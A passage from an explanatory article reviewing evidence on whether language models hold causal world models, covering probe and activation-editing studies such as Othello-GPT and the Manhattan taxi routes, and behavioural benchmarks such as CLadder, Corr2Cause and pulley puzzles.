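| Do edits have the predicted effect? | No, changing the count can't represent a catch | Yes, with familiar names | Yes |

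The untrained language model passes the editing test, so the tests have to be used together. The same procedure would work for a language model that answers questions about dropped balls. Researchers would choose a type of probe and a layer, fit the probe on drops from many heights up to 45 metres, and keep it unchanged during testing. If they tried every layer on the test cases and reported only the best result, they would be fitting the mapping to the test cases, as they would by rewriting the table.

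Researchers would then test the probe on drops that differ from those they fitted it on. For example, a ball dropped from 80 metres has heights of 80, 75, 60, 35 and 0 metres at one-second intervals. A ball dropped from 20 metres on the Moon is still about 16.8 metres up after two seconds, but a probe fitted only to the subtractions for Earth would give a height of zero. Researchers would also vary the wording, such as by using "sphere" instead of "ball" or feet instead of metres.

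Researchers have no agreed measure of how complicated a mapping is, but they can get a good idea from comparisons. They can fit the same kind of probe to the words of the prompt, to the activations of an untrained copy of the model, and to random labels. If the probe does about as well in any of these cases as it does on the trained model with the real labels, its success could come from the probe rather than the model. A complicated probe might still be legitimate if the model's later layers do the same decoding, but researchers would have to show this.

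The researchers would write down the expected result of each edit beforehand. Two seconds into a drop from 45 metres, the ball is at 25 metres and falling at 20 metres per second, so a second later it should be at 0. If they raise the model's value for the height to 40 metres and leave the speed alone, the model should output 15 metres. If they leave the height at 25 metres and set the speed to 0, as though someone had caught the ball and let go again, it should output 20 metres. A model that gave both answers, on drops not used to fit the mapping, would be much more like the device than the counter.

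## Evidence from inside the models

The device that stores a ball's height and speed is imaginary, so we can decide what its numbers stand for. With a trained network, researchers have to find out whether any activations stand for something in a similar way. The clearest experiments use small artificial worlds, such as a board game or a robot on a grid, where researchers know the exact state after every step.

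### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves such as E3, D3, C4 doesn't show the discs' colours, so one has to follow the whole game to know which moves are legal.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists. A program had generated the games by choosing legal moves at random. The training data didn't describe the board, and each move was just one of 60 words. On new games, the move Othello-GPT rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory can't explain this, because another copy trained without any game that began with C5,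 one of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares, only slightly fewer than with an untrained copy of the network. Probes with one extra layer misclassified about 1.7% with the trained network and about 26% with the untrained one, so these probes couldn't work out the board from just any record of the moves.

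In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li compares the network to a crow outside a window that hears people call out Othello moves and begins to call out legal moves itself. Someone then finds birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the discs on the board. To test whether the crow relies on the seeds, a person can rearrange them while it is distracted and listen to its next move.

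Li and colleagues did the equivalent with activation edits. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They repeated this in the later layers because the network would otherwise partly undo the change. They then compared the legal moves on the changed board with the same number of the network's most likely moves, counting an error for each illegal move included and each legal move missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it also displaces a right one, so the network made about one wrong choice in every 17 cases. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, where the network couldn't have relied on similar games.

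One reason for caution is that Sutter and colleagues' untrained networks also passed an editing test when the mapping was powerful enough. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a much simpler mapping for the Othello network. Their linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when trained to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, compared with 75% when trained to tell whether it was black or white.

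Simple arithmetic shows why it mattered whether the probe looked for a disc's colour or its owner. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc's owner is m = c × t, which is 1 for the player about to move and −1 for the opponent. If the network stores m and t, a probe for colour has to multiply them to get c, which no weighted sum can do. The rule for legal moves is the same for both players, so the network has little need to store colours.

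The edit became simpler too. To give a disc to the player about to move, Nanda and colleagues changed the activations x in each layer to

x′ = x + αd

where d is the probe's direction for "mine" on that square and α sets the size of the push. The average was 0.10 errors, about the same as with the earlier method. A single direction per square is far too simple to contain the rules of Othello, so the rules must be in the network. This makes Othello-GPT a convincing case of a network that tracks a situation and uses what it tracks.

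The result doesn't depend on one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen. They report that the models recovered the board's layout with up to 99% accuracy and represented it in similar ways.

### Many small rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, gives evidence that Othello-GPT works out the current board using many rules that each cover a small part of it. The network can't update the board after every move, as a person following the game would, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

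One rule concerns the neighbouring squares A4 to D4. If someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its activations for B4, C4 and D4 toward "belongs to the opponent". This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct it. The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 arrangements of discs that make some move legal, and single neurons in three of the layers identified 75% of these almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone, which helps because corner squares are hardly ever legal early on.

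The researchers' best guess was that the network has only a collection of such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned one concise procedure. A reader of their report objected that this contrast may be misleading. An ordinary program for checking legal moves also makes a long series of local checks, and if it made them all at once, an observer might see only a mass of unrelated rules. The network's rules might likewise amount to a single procedure if a short description could generate them all.

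Nanda and colleagues also found shortcuts. From about the middle of a game, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than their probes could read the whole board correctly. When few squares are empty, it may be possible to identify the legal ones without information about every disc's color. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it apparently uses both that representation and the shortcuts.

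None of this counts against the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board, because untidy methods can produce a world model. But such methods make it harder to predict how the network would perform on unusual games. The test with impossible boards doesn't settle that question, because the edits changed the representation of the board after the network had largely computed it, and so bypassed many of the rules that produce it.

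### A robot and its instructions

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model on text that is closer to language than Othello moves, which only label squares. Each word in their text is an instruction to a simulated robot that moves around a grid of 64 squares. Each training example contained five pairs of grids, followed by a program of six to ten instructions that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. The text never showed the grid partway through a program. After training on 500,000 randomly chosen programs, the model could write a correct one for 92.4% of new tasks.

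While the model wrote programs, Jin and Rinard used probes to read three facts about the robot from the model's activations: which way the robot was facing, how far it had moved from its starting point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The most powerful probe had a combined score of 82%. In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose and closely tracked the model's growing success at writing programs.

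This result could have come from the probes themselves. If the activations contained only a list of the instructions so far, a probe might have learned to follow the instructions itself. Jin and Rinard therefore changed what the instructions meant and trained new probes on the same activations. If the robot faces north, the program "turn right, move" normally takes it one square east. With left and right swapped, the same program takes it one square west. In a more drastic version, "turn right" means "move" and "move" means "turn left", so the robot ends up one square north, facing west. A probe that was only following a list of instructions should learn any of these meanings about equally well.

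| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | Meanings scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63% | 57% | 53% |
| One extra layer | 79% | 77% | 67% |
| Two extra layers | 82% | 81% | 76% |

All the probes did worse with the changed meanings. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin explains that a probe should struggle with these meanings if the activations encode the robot's real movements. The differences suggest that the model's activations encode something about where the robot is, and not just the instructions. But even when the meanings were scrambled, the most powerful probe scored 76%, only six points below its 82% on the original ones. Since the model never learned the scrambled meanings, the probe may also be working out much of the answer itself when it is tested on the original ones. The linear probe's result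 is more convincing as evidence about the model, though its 63% is far below the near-perfect accuracy of probes that read the board in Othello-GPT.

Jin and Rinard also suggest that the model represents what it is about to write, but their evidence for this is weaker. The most powerful probe scored 77% at predicting the robot's state two instructions ahead, while someone who knew the current state and assumed it wouldn't change would score 76%. For one instruction ahead, that assumption would score higher than the probe.

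The researchers didn't edit the activations, so the study can't show that the model uses what the probes found. Rinard told MIT News that the results are consistent with the model using its internal states to solve the task, but that the experiments "are not designed to answer this next question". The model's success shows that it learned what the instructions do, at least well enough to choose them, but not whether it chooses them by keeping track of the robot.

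### Directions through Manhattan

A network can also give excellent answers, and have activations that pass a probe test, without having a consistent internal map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this in transformers trained on taxi routes. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, wrote a route for each as a list of directions like "east" and "north", and trained the transformers to predict the next direction. One network learned from the shortest routes, one from routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, and one from random wanderings.

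All three networks gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips. The one trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Linear probes also recovered the car's current intersection from the activations in more than 90% of cases.

But getting the next step right is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect Four board with seven columns of 1,000 spaces each. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

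They therefore also ran a test like the one with the frog on the lily pads. If two cars reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, a network with an accurate map should allow the same onward routes for both. Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of the network's directions with other valid ones that still left a way to the destination.

| Routes used in training | Probe finds the intersection | Same continuations from the same place | Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes with a 10% chance |
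|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with altered street lengths | 92% | 5% | 52% | 3% |
| Random wanderings | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about a third of routes that long would include at least one detour. Nearly a third of the network's routes became invalid, so a single detour must usually have been enough to cause the failure.

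In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa describes the test as closing 1% of the streets, which cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The test in the paper is closer to diverting the car down another street without changing the map. A network with an accurate internal map and the car's position could plan a new route from there. The network trained on the shortest routes couldn't, even though a probe could usually find the position in its activations.

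Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. They started with the real intersections and added a new street only when real streets couldn't explain a network's route. The map from the network trained on random wanderings had streets that pointed in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether a few mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

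The network trained on random wanderings still produced valid routes 97% of the time when there was a 50% chance of a detour at every step, so MIT's article overstates the result when it says that detours caused all the networks to fail. The 97% figure is also hard to reconcile with the idea that an incoherent map makes a network useless. The test of continuations is very demanding, because it treats a direction as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%. A network could fail by giving a wrong turn a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another, although this would rarely affect where the car went.

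The same study tested general language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further statements after each set, and it scored only 21% on the test of continuations. GPT-4 is now very old, so this result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that the problem isn't limited to small networks trained on one task.

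### Cups, tables and capital cities

Researchers can look for one kind of fact inside a general language model, even though they can't write down the complete state of the world it has read about. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for the positions of objects. They gave a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 sentences like "The cup is above the table" and found that linear probes could identify the spatial relation almost perfectly.

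Tehenan and colleagues then looked for a geometry like that of real space, where "above and to the right" is the sum of a step up and a step to the right. They first kept only the few dimensions that best captured the differences between relations. In those dimensions, the activations for the four combinations of "above" or "below" with "left" or "right" pointed an average of about 6 degrees away from the corresponding sums. When they added "in front" and "behind", the angles were as large as 34 degrees. In the full activations, the average for the first four combinations was about 67 degrees. The close match therefore exists only in a small part of the activations, which the researchers picked out for this purpose. That isn't a fault in itself, but it makes it more important to know whether the model uses that part.

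To test this, the researchers added the direction for a relation to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The model's answer matched the added relation in all 100 cases each for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and only 5 for "behind".

However, the prompt contains the words the probes were trained to identify. A probe that only detected the word "above" would also do almost perfectly, so the probe result doesn't meet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's requirement that no equally simple formula work on the raw input. Similarly, editing the activations toward "above" may make the model more likely to say "above" without moving the cup in any representation of the room. A better test would check a consequence that uses different words. If an edit moves the cup from above the table to below it, the model should also stop saying that the cup would land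 on the table if dropped. Tehenan and colleagues studied only fixed positions and say that movement is beyond the scope of their work.

A well-known edit to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, raises the same question. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's activations that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in several languages and in pictures. When they held this pattern at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The pattern clearly affects what the model writes, but making a model talk about a bridge all the time doesn't show that it would get the right consequences if a fact about the bridge were changed.

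Anthropic's later work on tracing intermediate steps comes closer to this. In 2025 its researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They traced a path through the model from "Dallas" to activations for Texas, and from there to "Austin". When they replaced the activations for Texas with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only associated Dallas with Austin, this replacement wouldn't have produced California's capital. So the model used an intermediate fact that the prompt didn't mention, that Dallas is in Texas.

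One limit of the tracing is that the researchers did it in a simplified copy of the model, although they used edits to check the results on the original. They also said the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Texas example is about a fixed fact, so in Andreas's terms, a model could answer the question with a map, which doesn't have to represent how things change or respond to an intervention.

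### Editing how a ball moves

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study that edits a general language model's internal representation of a ball's height, speed or support and then checks whether the model predicts what should happen next. The field is busy, so such a study could easily have been missed.

The closest study on a language model is *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). In its experiments, a model with seven billion weights reads a sequence of moves and writes down the state after each one. The researchers edit the state inside the model and check whether it applies the next move to the edited state. For example, if the state is 4 and an edit changes it to 7, a move that adds 2 should lead to 9. This is the right kind of test because the answer 9 appears in neither the edit nor the prompt. But the researchers trained the model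 specifically to track these states, and a number that changes by a fixed rule is very different from a ball in a park.

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) studied models that generate video by starting with random noise and gradually turning it into a moving picture. The researchers trained probes to identify from the activations whether a ball would roll left or right. In cases where the ball rolled left, they then pushed the activations toward "right" early in the process and left everything else unchanged. This reversed the ball's direction more often than a control edit or prompting did. The researchers judged success by the motion in the finished video, so the result is better evidence than a probe alone that the models use this information. However, direction was the simplest quantity for which they found a usable edit, and a ball can roll right instead of left without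 obeying any particular physical law.

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) also describes edits to the direction of motion. The researchers had to change about 20 directions in the activations together to bring a separate probe's reading within 12 degrees of the target. With five or fewer, the reading was off by more than 50 degrees. Even a simple quantity like an angle can evidently be spread widely across a network. Because the researchers checked the edit with a probe, the result shows that the information in the activations changed, but not that the video changed to match.

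In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and Mukhopadhyay (2025) edited a model trained on physics simulations. Their edits could add or remove whirlpools in a simulated fluid, and speed up or slow down a simulation. Some edits derived from one physical system also worked on others, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than the look of one kind of fluid.

An edit inside a model can fairly easily make a whirlpool appear, but making it drift and fade as it should is harder. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires that an edit start the intended sequence of later states without further help, and that the result differ from what happens with no edit, a random edit or an edit aimed at the wrong target. For example, if someone edited a falling ball's speed to zero, the ball would have to speed up again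 from there.

### Causes in the network and causes in the world

A successful edit shows that some activations cause the network's output, but not that the network has information about causes in the world. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies Pearl's levels to findings about networks themselves. A probe establishes an association between activations and a fact, while an edit tests what the output would be if the activations were different.

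For example, a network trained on the park keeper's log could have a state for "the flag is moving" and use it to predict that the ball will roll. If researchers edited the state from "still" to "moving", the network would predict a rolling ball, and the edit would count as a success. But if somebody waved the flag by hand in the windy park, that prediction would be wrong half the time. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) makes a related distinction between a model that represents objects separately and one that captures how the objects change when somebody acts on them.

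So the edit has to correspond to a change someone could make in the world, and the researchers have to know what that change would do.

| Experiment | Does the network track the situation? | Does it use what it tracks? | Is it right about outside changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, random games | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the next move |
| Jin and Rinard's robot programs | Probably, though the probes may do part of the work | Untested | It can choose instructions that have the right effect |
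| Manhattan, shortest routes | It has the car's position | No edits, and its directions depend on the route taken | No, detours derail it |
| Manhattan, random wanderings | It has the car's position | No edits | Mostly, for detours |
| Llama 3.2 and object positions | Perhaps only the words | Yes, to name a direction | Untested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku and Dallas | Yes | Yes | Untested |
| Rolling ball in generated video | Yes | Yes | Only left and right tested |

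The strongest result comes from Othello-GPT. Editing a disc in the network's internal representation of the board is like turning a disc over by hand during a game, which never happens in the training data. After the edit, the network correctly predicted which moves would be legal, so in that limited sense it has a causal model of the board. But the test covered only the next move. To continue the game, the network would have to work out the board again from a list of moves that doesn't mention the turned disc.

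Its training data may explain part of this success. Vafa and colleagues compared it with a network that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games. When the researchers forced the networks to make different moves, the one trained on random games kept making legal moves almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. In the MIT article, Vafa attributes the difference to the bad moves in random play that champions would never make. Random moves also resemble an experiment. A champion chooses a move because of the position, much as the children in the park prefer to kick balls on hard ground, while a random player is like the person who kicks balls wherever they lie.

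There were also far more random games, about 20 million against 140,000, so the amount of data could account for the difference. The street study makes this less likely. The network trained on routes with altered street lengths had 1.5 billion weights and 31 million training routes, but it still failed on detours. The network trained on random wanderings, which was the same size and had about three times as many routes, handled detours well.

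Human writing is more like the championship games, because people act for reasons and choose what to write about. It also covers far more kinds of situations than taxi routes or Othello, and includes reports of accidents, mistakes and experiments. Othello-GPT shows that next-word training can produce a state that responds correctly to an outside change, but its training data was unusually well suited to producing one.

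## Evidence from questions about everyday causes

Most companies with leading models don't publish the weights, so outside researchers can't edit the activations and can only study the models' answers to questions. One correct answer, such as that a dropped ball falls, is weak evidence of a causal model, because a system that only matches patterns would give the same answer.

A question about what happens when a hand lets go of a ball is more informative when researchers also vary its details. If the ball is resting on a table, the correct answer is that it stays there. If the ball is blue, it should still fall. Researchers need both kinds of change because a system that always answers "it falls" will pass every test in which the change is irrelevant, and a system that gives a new answer whenever the words change will pass many of the tests in which the change matters.

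Invented numbers can illustrate how much this helps. If a causal model and a pattern matcher would each be right about the dropped ball 99% of the time, a right answer favours neither explanation. But suppose the causal model would be right about the ball on the table 95% of the time and the pattern matcher only 50%. A right answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the causal model by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and ten right answers to unrelated questions of this kind multiply them by 1.9¹⁰, or about 600. Nobody knows the real percentages, and a pattern matcher that had seen similar questions would do better than 50%.

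### Soup, wagons and compasses

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, psychologists Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 people and 46 language models questions about everyday causes. Each of the 433 questions describes a small scene with a blank and two possible answers. The blank is either the outcome or an earlier detail that would explain it.

People were right 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They often went wrong when one or two words changed.

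| Scene | Blank | Right answer | How people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup is on the stove, and Ali turns on the stove | The soup gets warmer or colder | Warmer | Mostly right |
| Soup is on the table, and Ali turns on the stove | The soup gets warmer or colder | Colder | Often wrong |
| Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets colder | Where the soup is | On the table | Mostly right |
| Coffee is on the table, and Ali turns on the stove | The coffee gets warmer or colder | Colder | 79% right |
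| Stew is on the table, and Ali turns on the stove | The stew gets warmer or colder | Colder | Under 1% right |
| Ali pushes on a wagon, and it moves | Where Ali is | Not in the wagon | Mostly right |
| Ali is in a wagon and pushes on it | What the wagon does | It doesn't move | Consistently wrong |

People had similar trouble with compass directions. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. The same is true of a painting, but people answered 64% of such questions correctly for distant things like cities and 58% for nearby things like paintings. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that "Chicago" brings to mind an outdoor scene in which north is a fixed direction, while "painting" brings to mind an indoor scene such as a museum, where people are unlikely to think in compass directions.

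Many of the models made the same mistakes as people. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google with 12 billion weights, matched people most closely and was right 61% of the time. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, its performance had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. Simple measures of how common the wording was didn't explain the similarity.

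The strongest models did better than people. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, was right 90% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 87%. Their answers also resembled people's less, since they avoided many of the mistakes people made.

### What the attention heads responded to

Studdiford and Lupyan studied how the open models arrived at human-like answers by examining the models' attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They wrote six variants of each question. Three changed a detail that affects the answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and three changed a detail that doesn't, such as replacing a painting with a mountain.

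They then estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would shift if a single head's activations came from a variant instead of the original question. Some of Gemma's heads were sensitive to the structure of the problem, responding mainly to the change from "north" to "south", while others were sensitive to its content, responding mainly to the change from a painting to a mountain.

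Studdiford and Lupyan next switched off attention heads by setting their outputs to zero. Removing the heads most sensitive to content quickly made the model's answers less like people's. Removing the heads most sensitive to structure had less effect than removing the same number of random heads. This pattern held on average across 15 models, and the content-sensitive heads also mattered more for getting the answers right. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models encode some abstract structure, but that their human-like answers come mostly from pattern matching.

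This is good evidence that content matters inside the models, but weaker evidence that they lack causal models. A system that reasoned perfectly about soup and stoves would still need a part that registers what is on the table, and it would fail if someone switched that part off. The content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, where damage affects all later layers, so random heads from across the network are an imperfect comparison. The estimates also covered only a head's direct effect on the output. A head that supplied the structure of the problem to later layers could have a large effect that the method would miss, although Studdiford and Lupyan report that their estimates closely matched the results of switching heads off.

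### When people make the same mistakes

Critics often take mistakes like these as proof that language models don't understand causes. But people make such mistakes too, so the same reasoning implies that people don't understand causes either, which Studdiford and Lupyan consider dubious. Anyone who still concludes from these mistakes that the models lack understanding, but people don't, has to explain people's mistakes in a way that doesn't also apply to the models.

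One explanation is that people have a causal model of stoves but don't always use it. Someone who has just said that the stew gets warmer can usually see the mistake once it is pointed out. But a language model might also have a causal model that it doesn't always use, and a wrong answer doesn't rule this out. The critic would have to show that people catch their mistakes and models don't. Studdiford and Lupyan had a second group of people answer again the questions they had got wrong. These people often repeated their mistakes and even wrote justifications for them. DeepSeek-R1 tended to write longer reasoning on the questions that people found harder, and it usually got the answer right.

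People may also have understood the scene differently from the researchers. Writers seldom mention a stove for no reason, so a reader may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. That would explain why nearly everyone was wrong about the stew but most people were right about the coffee, which people don't usually heat on a stove. If so, the wrong answer reflects sensible knowledge of cooking and storytelling, and a model trained on human stories could give the same answer for the same reason.

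The similarity is also less surprising because the models learned from text that people wrote. A model could pick up a human bias from that text without sharing whatever produces the bias in people. Studdiford and Lupyan could edit activations only in the models, so their conclusion that people also match patterns depends on the similarity between people's answers and the models' answers.

Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't look inside the strongest language models, so they couldn't tell whether these have more abstract causal models or match patterns in a way that suits the questions better. They think pattern matching is the simpler explanation. Either way, a model's resemblance to people is a poor measure of its causal knowledge, since the models that got the most questions right resembled people less.

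### Counting pulleys

An older set of experiments separated three things that a model might know about a machine. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, used pulleys, which psychologists have long used to study how people picture moving parts. A pulley system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. If n stretches of rope hold up the weight and there is no friction, each carries an equal share, so the person has to pull with a force of

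F = W / n

where W is the weight and n is the mechanical advantage. Four stretches of rope reduce a 100-newton load to a 25-newton pull. Counting pulleys is an unreliable shortcut, because a pulley fixed to the ceiling may only change the direction of the rope. A single fixed pulley gives an advantage of 1, whereas a single pulley that rises with the weight gives an advantage of 2.

In the first study, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic estimated the mechanical advantage of 810 pulley systems from the code that draws each diagram, without seeing the pictures. The right answer was always between 1 and 5. Robertson and Wolff had added pulleys that didn't affect the answer and parts that didn't belong to any system. The models were right 23% to 26% of the time, just above the 20% expected from guessing among five numbers. But their estimates tended to rise with the true value, most clearly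 for GPT-4o. The models ignored rope thickness and ceiling height, and the best predictor of their answers was the number of pulleys.

The second study paired each working system with a jumble of the same parts. The models weren't told that one system didn't work, but 81% of the time they picked the working one as having the greater mechanical advantage. Their explanations were often wrong. In one case, GPT-4 chose the working system and explained that it had more pulleys, but both had three.

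In the third, harder study, Robertson and Wolff rearranged the parts so that everything looked connected but pulling the rope put no force on the weight.

| Study | What the model had to do | Average accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give the mechanical advantage | 24% | 20% |
| 2 | Tell a working system from a jumble | 81% | 50% |
| 3 | Tell a working system from one that looks connected but can't lift the weight | 51% | 50% |

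In the third study, GPT-4o scored 55% and Claude 3 Opus scored 46%. If GPT-4o had understood some of the systems, it should have got the same pairs right when the two diagrams were swapped, but it didn't. A conference abstract of the work, *LLMs have "mental" models* (2025), covers only the first two studies, so its conclusion is more optimistic.

Only the third study tests causal knowledge, because the right answer depends on what happens when someone pulls the rope. The models failed it, but they may have had trouble working out which parts touched, since they were given a list of coordinates, while people in the classic experiments looked at diagrams. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but the test would work just as well on a new model.

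### Formal questions about causes

Other researchers remove everyday knowledge from the questions. In Corr2Cause, a well-known test of this kind, the model gets a list of which variables are correlated and which aren't, and must judge whether a causal claim follows. Suppose kicks and slopes are each correlated with rolling but not with each other. If there are no hidden variables, both must cause rolling, because a chain of causes or a shared cause would have made kicks and slopes correlated too. Most lists leave several possibilities open, in which case the right answer is that the claim doesn't follow.

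GPT-4 did badly on Corr2Cause. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) report in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* that only 21% of the claims it accepted were valid inferences, and that it accepted fewer than half of the valid ones. Smaller models trained on the test's own examples scored far higher, but their scores dropped when the questions were reworded. One model's F1 score, which combines both kinds of error on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 95 to 55.

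By 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini had reached an F1 score of 66 with a single prompt, compared with GPT-4's 29. It reached 84 when the researchers split the problem into four steps with a separate prompt for each. But even the single prompt described a standard method for finding causes, so part of the gain over GPT-4 may have come from the instructions. The results show that o3-mini could carry out a causal method reasonably well, but not whether it would think of the method itself when a problem calls for it.

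CLadder (2023) is a program that generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues gave nearly 10,000 new CLadder questions to models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4 got 71% right. GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.5% when it could reason before answering, and GPT-5.5 got 94.7%.

Clarke and colleagues don't think these scores show causal reasoning. A typical question might say that 30% of balls roll if nobody kicks them and 74% roll if somebody does, describe what affects what, and ask whether kicking makes a ball more likely to roll. The description should matter, because children might prefer to kick balls on hard ground, where balls roll more easily. In CLadder, however, comparing the first two percentages nearly always gives the right answer. A random forest, a simple statistical program, got 87% right after learning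 from features like these and the presence of certain phrases. The questions are on the internet, so the language models may have learned the same shortcuts in training.

When Clarke and colleagues deleted the background and the description of what affects what from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the percentages, which made the answers impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes could also affect accuracy far more than they should. In one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when "hard-working" was changed to "working".

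The high scores after deletions show that CLadder can't distinguish reasoning from good guessing, but they don't show that the models only guessed. The models had to answer yes or no, and someone who understands causes well can make a good guess from the remaining information. If a question says that only 5% of unkicked balls roll and leaves out the figure for kicked balls, "yes" is a sensible guess.

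The scores for separate kinds of question also don't fit the idea that the models rely on the same shortcuts as the random forest.

| Kind of CLadder question | Random forest | GPT-4 | GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 87% | 71% | 94% |
| Average effect of doing something | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Misleading link between two causes of the same effect | 100% | 63% | 70% |
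| What would have happened, when the rules leave nothing to chance | 49% | 67% | 93% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on the questions in the third row, where the answer depends only on whether the question contains "not", which is the easiest shortcut to learn. On the counterfactual questions in the last row, the random forest's shortcuts were useless, but GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly always right. It may have learned subtler patterns that the random forest missed, but it is at least as plausible that it worked out the answers.

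However, Clarke and colleagues found that every commercial model scored between 48% and 53% on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions about abstract variables. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52% with reasoning. If these scores are right, success on CLadder barely carries over to similar questions. But it is strange that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, especially when the random forest got 79%. The models had to answer in one word, and the questions or instructions may have misled them, so the result needs an independent check.

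Formal tests also leave out the main difficulty of everyday causes, which is that nobody lists the relevant variables. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test of six models on 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. About half the questions concern science and technology, where an answer has to respect constraints such as physical laws. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100 overall, and its two component scores for science and technology were 73 and 64. The researchers found answers that skipped causal steps or drifted away from the premise.

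Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. Half of the score depends on whether the answer clearly states each causal link, and half on how well it covers a list of points written for that question. An answer could therefore lose marks for being brief, or gain them for clearly stating a link that doesn't exist, so these scores don't mean that a third of the answers were wrong. The test is better for finding gaps in explanations than for measuring how much physics a model knows.

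### Queens that jump over knights

The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that failures like these have a common cause. In his mid-2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable representation of things in some part of the world. A chess program has one, because it stores which piece is on which square and changes the record after each move. Marcus claims that language models have no such representation.

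Marcus's main example is chess. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen can't jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game with one of his readers. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to play illegal moves within a few turns. Marcus also played tic-tac-toe against Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, using y and z in place of X and O. He won in four moves, but Grok kept playing as if the game weren't over. The change of letters shouldn't have mattered, so this resembles the questions about stew and coffee.

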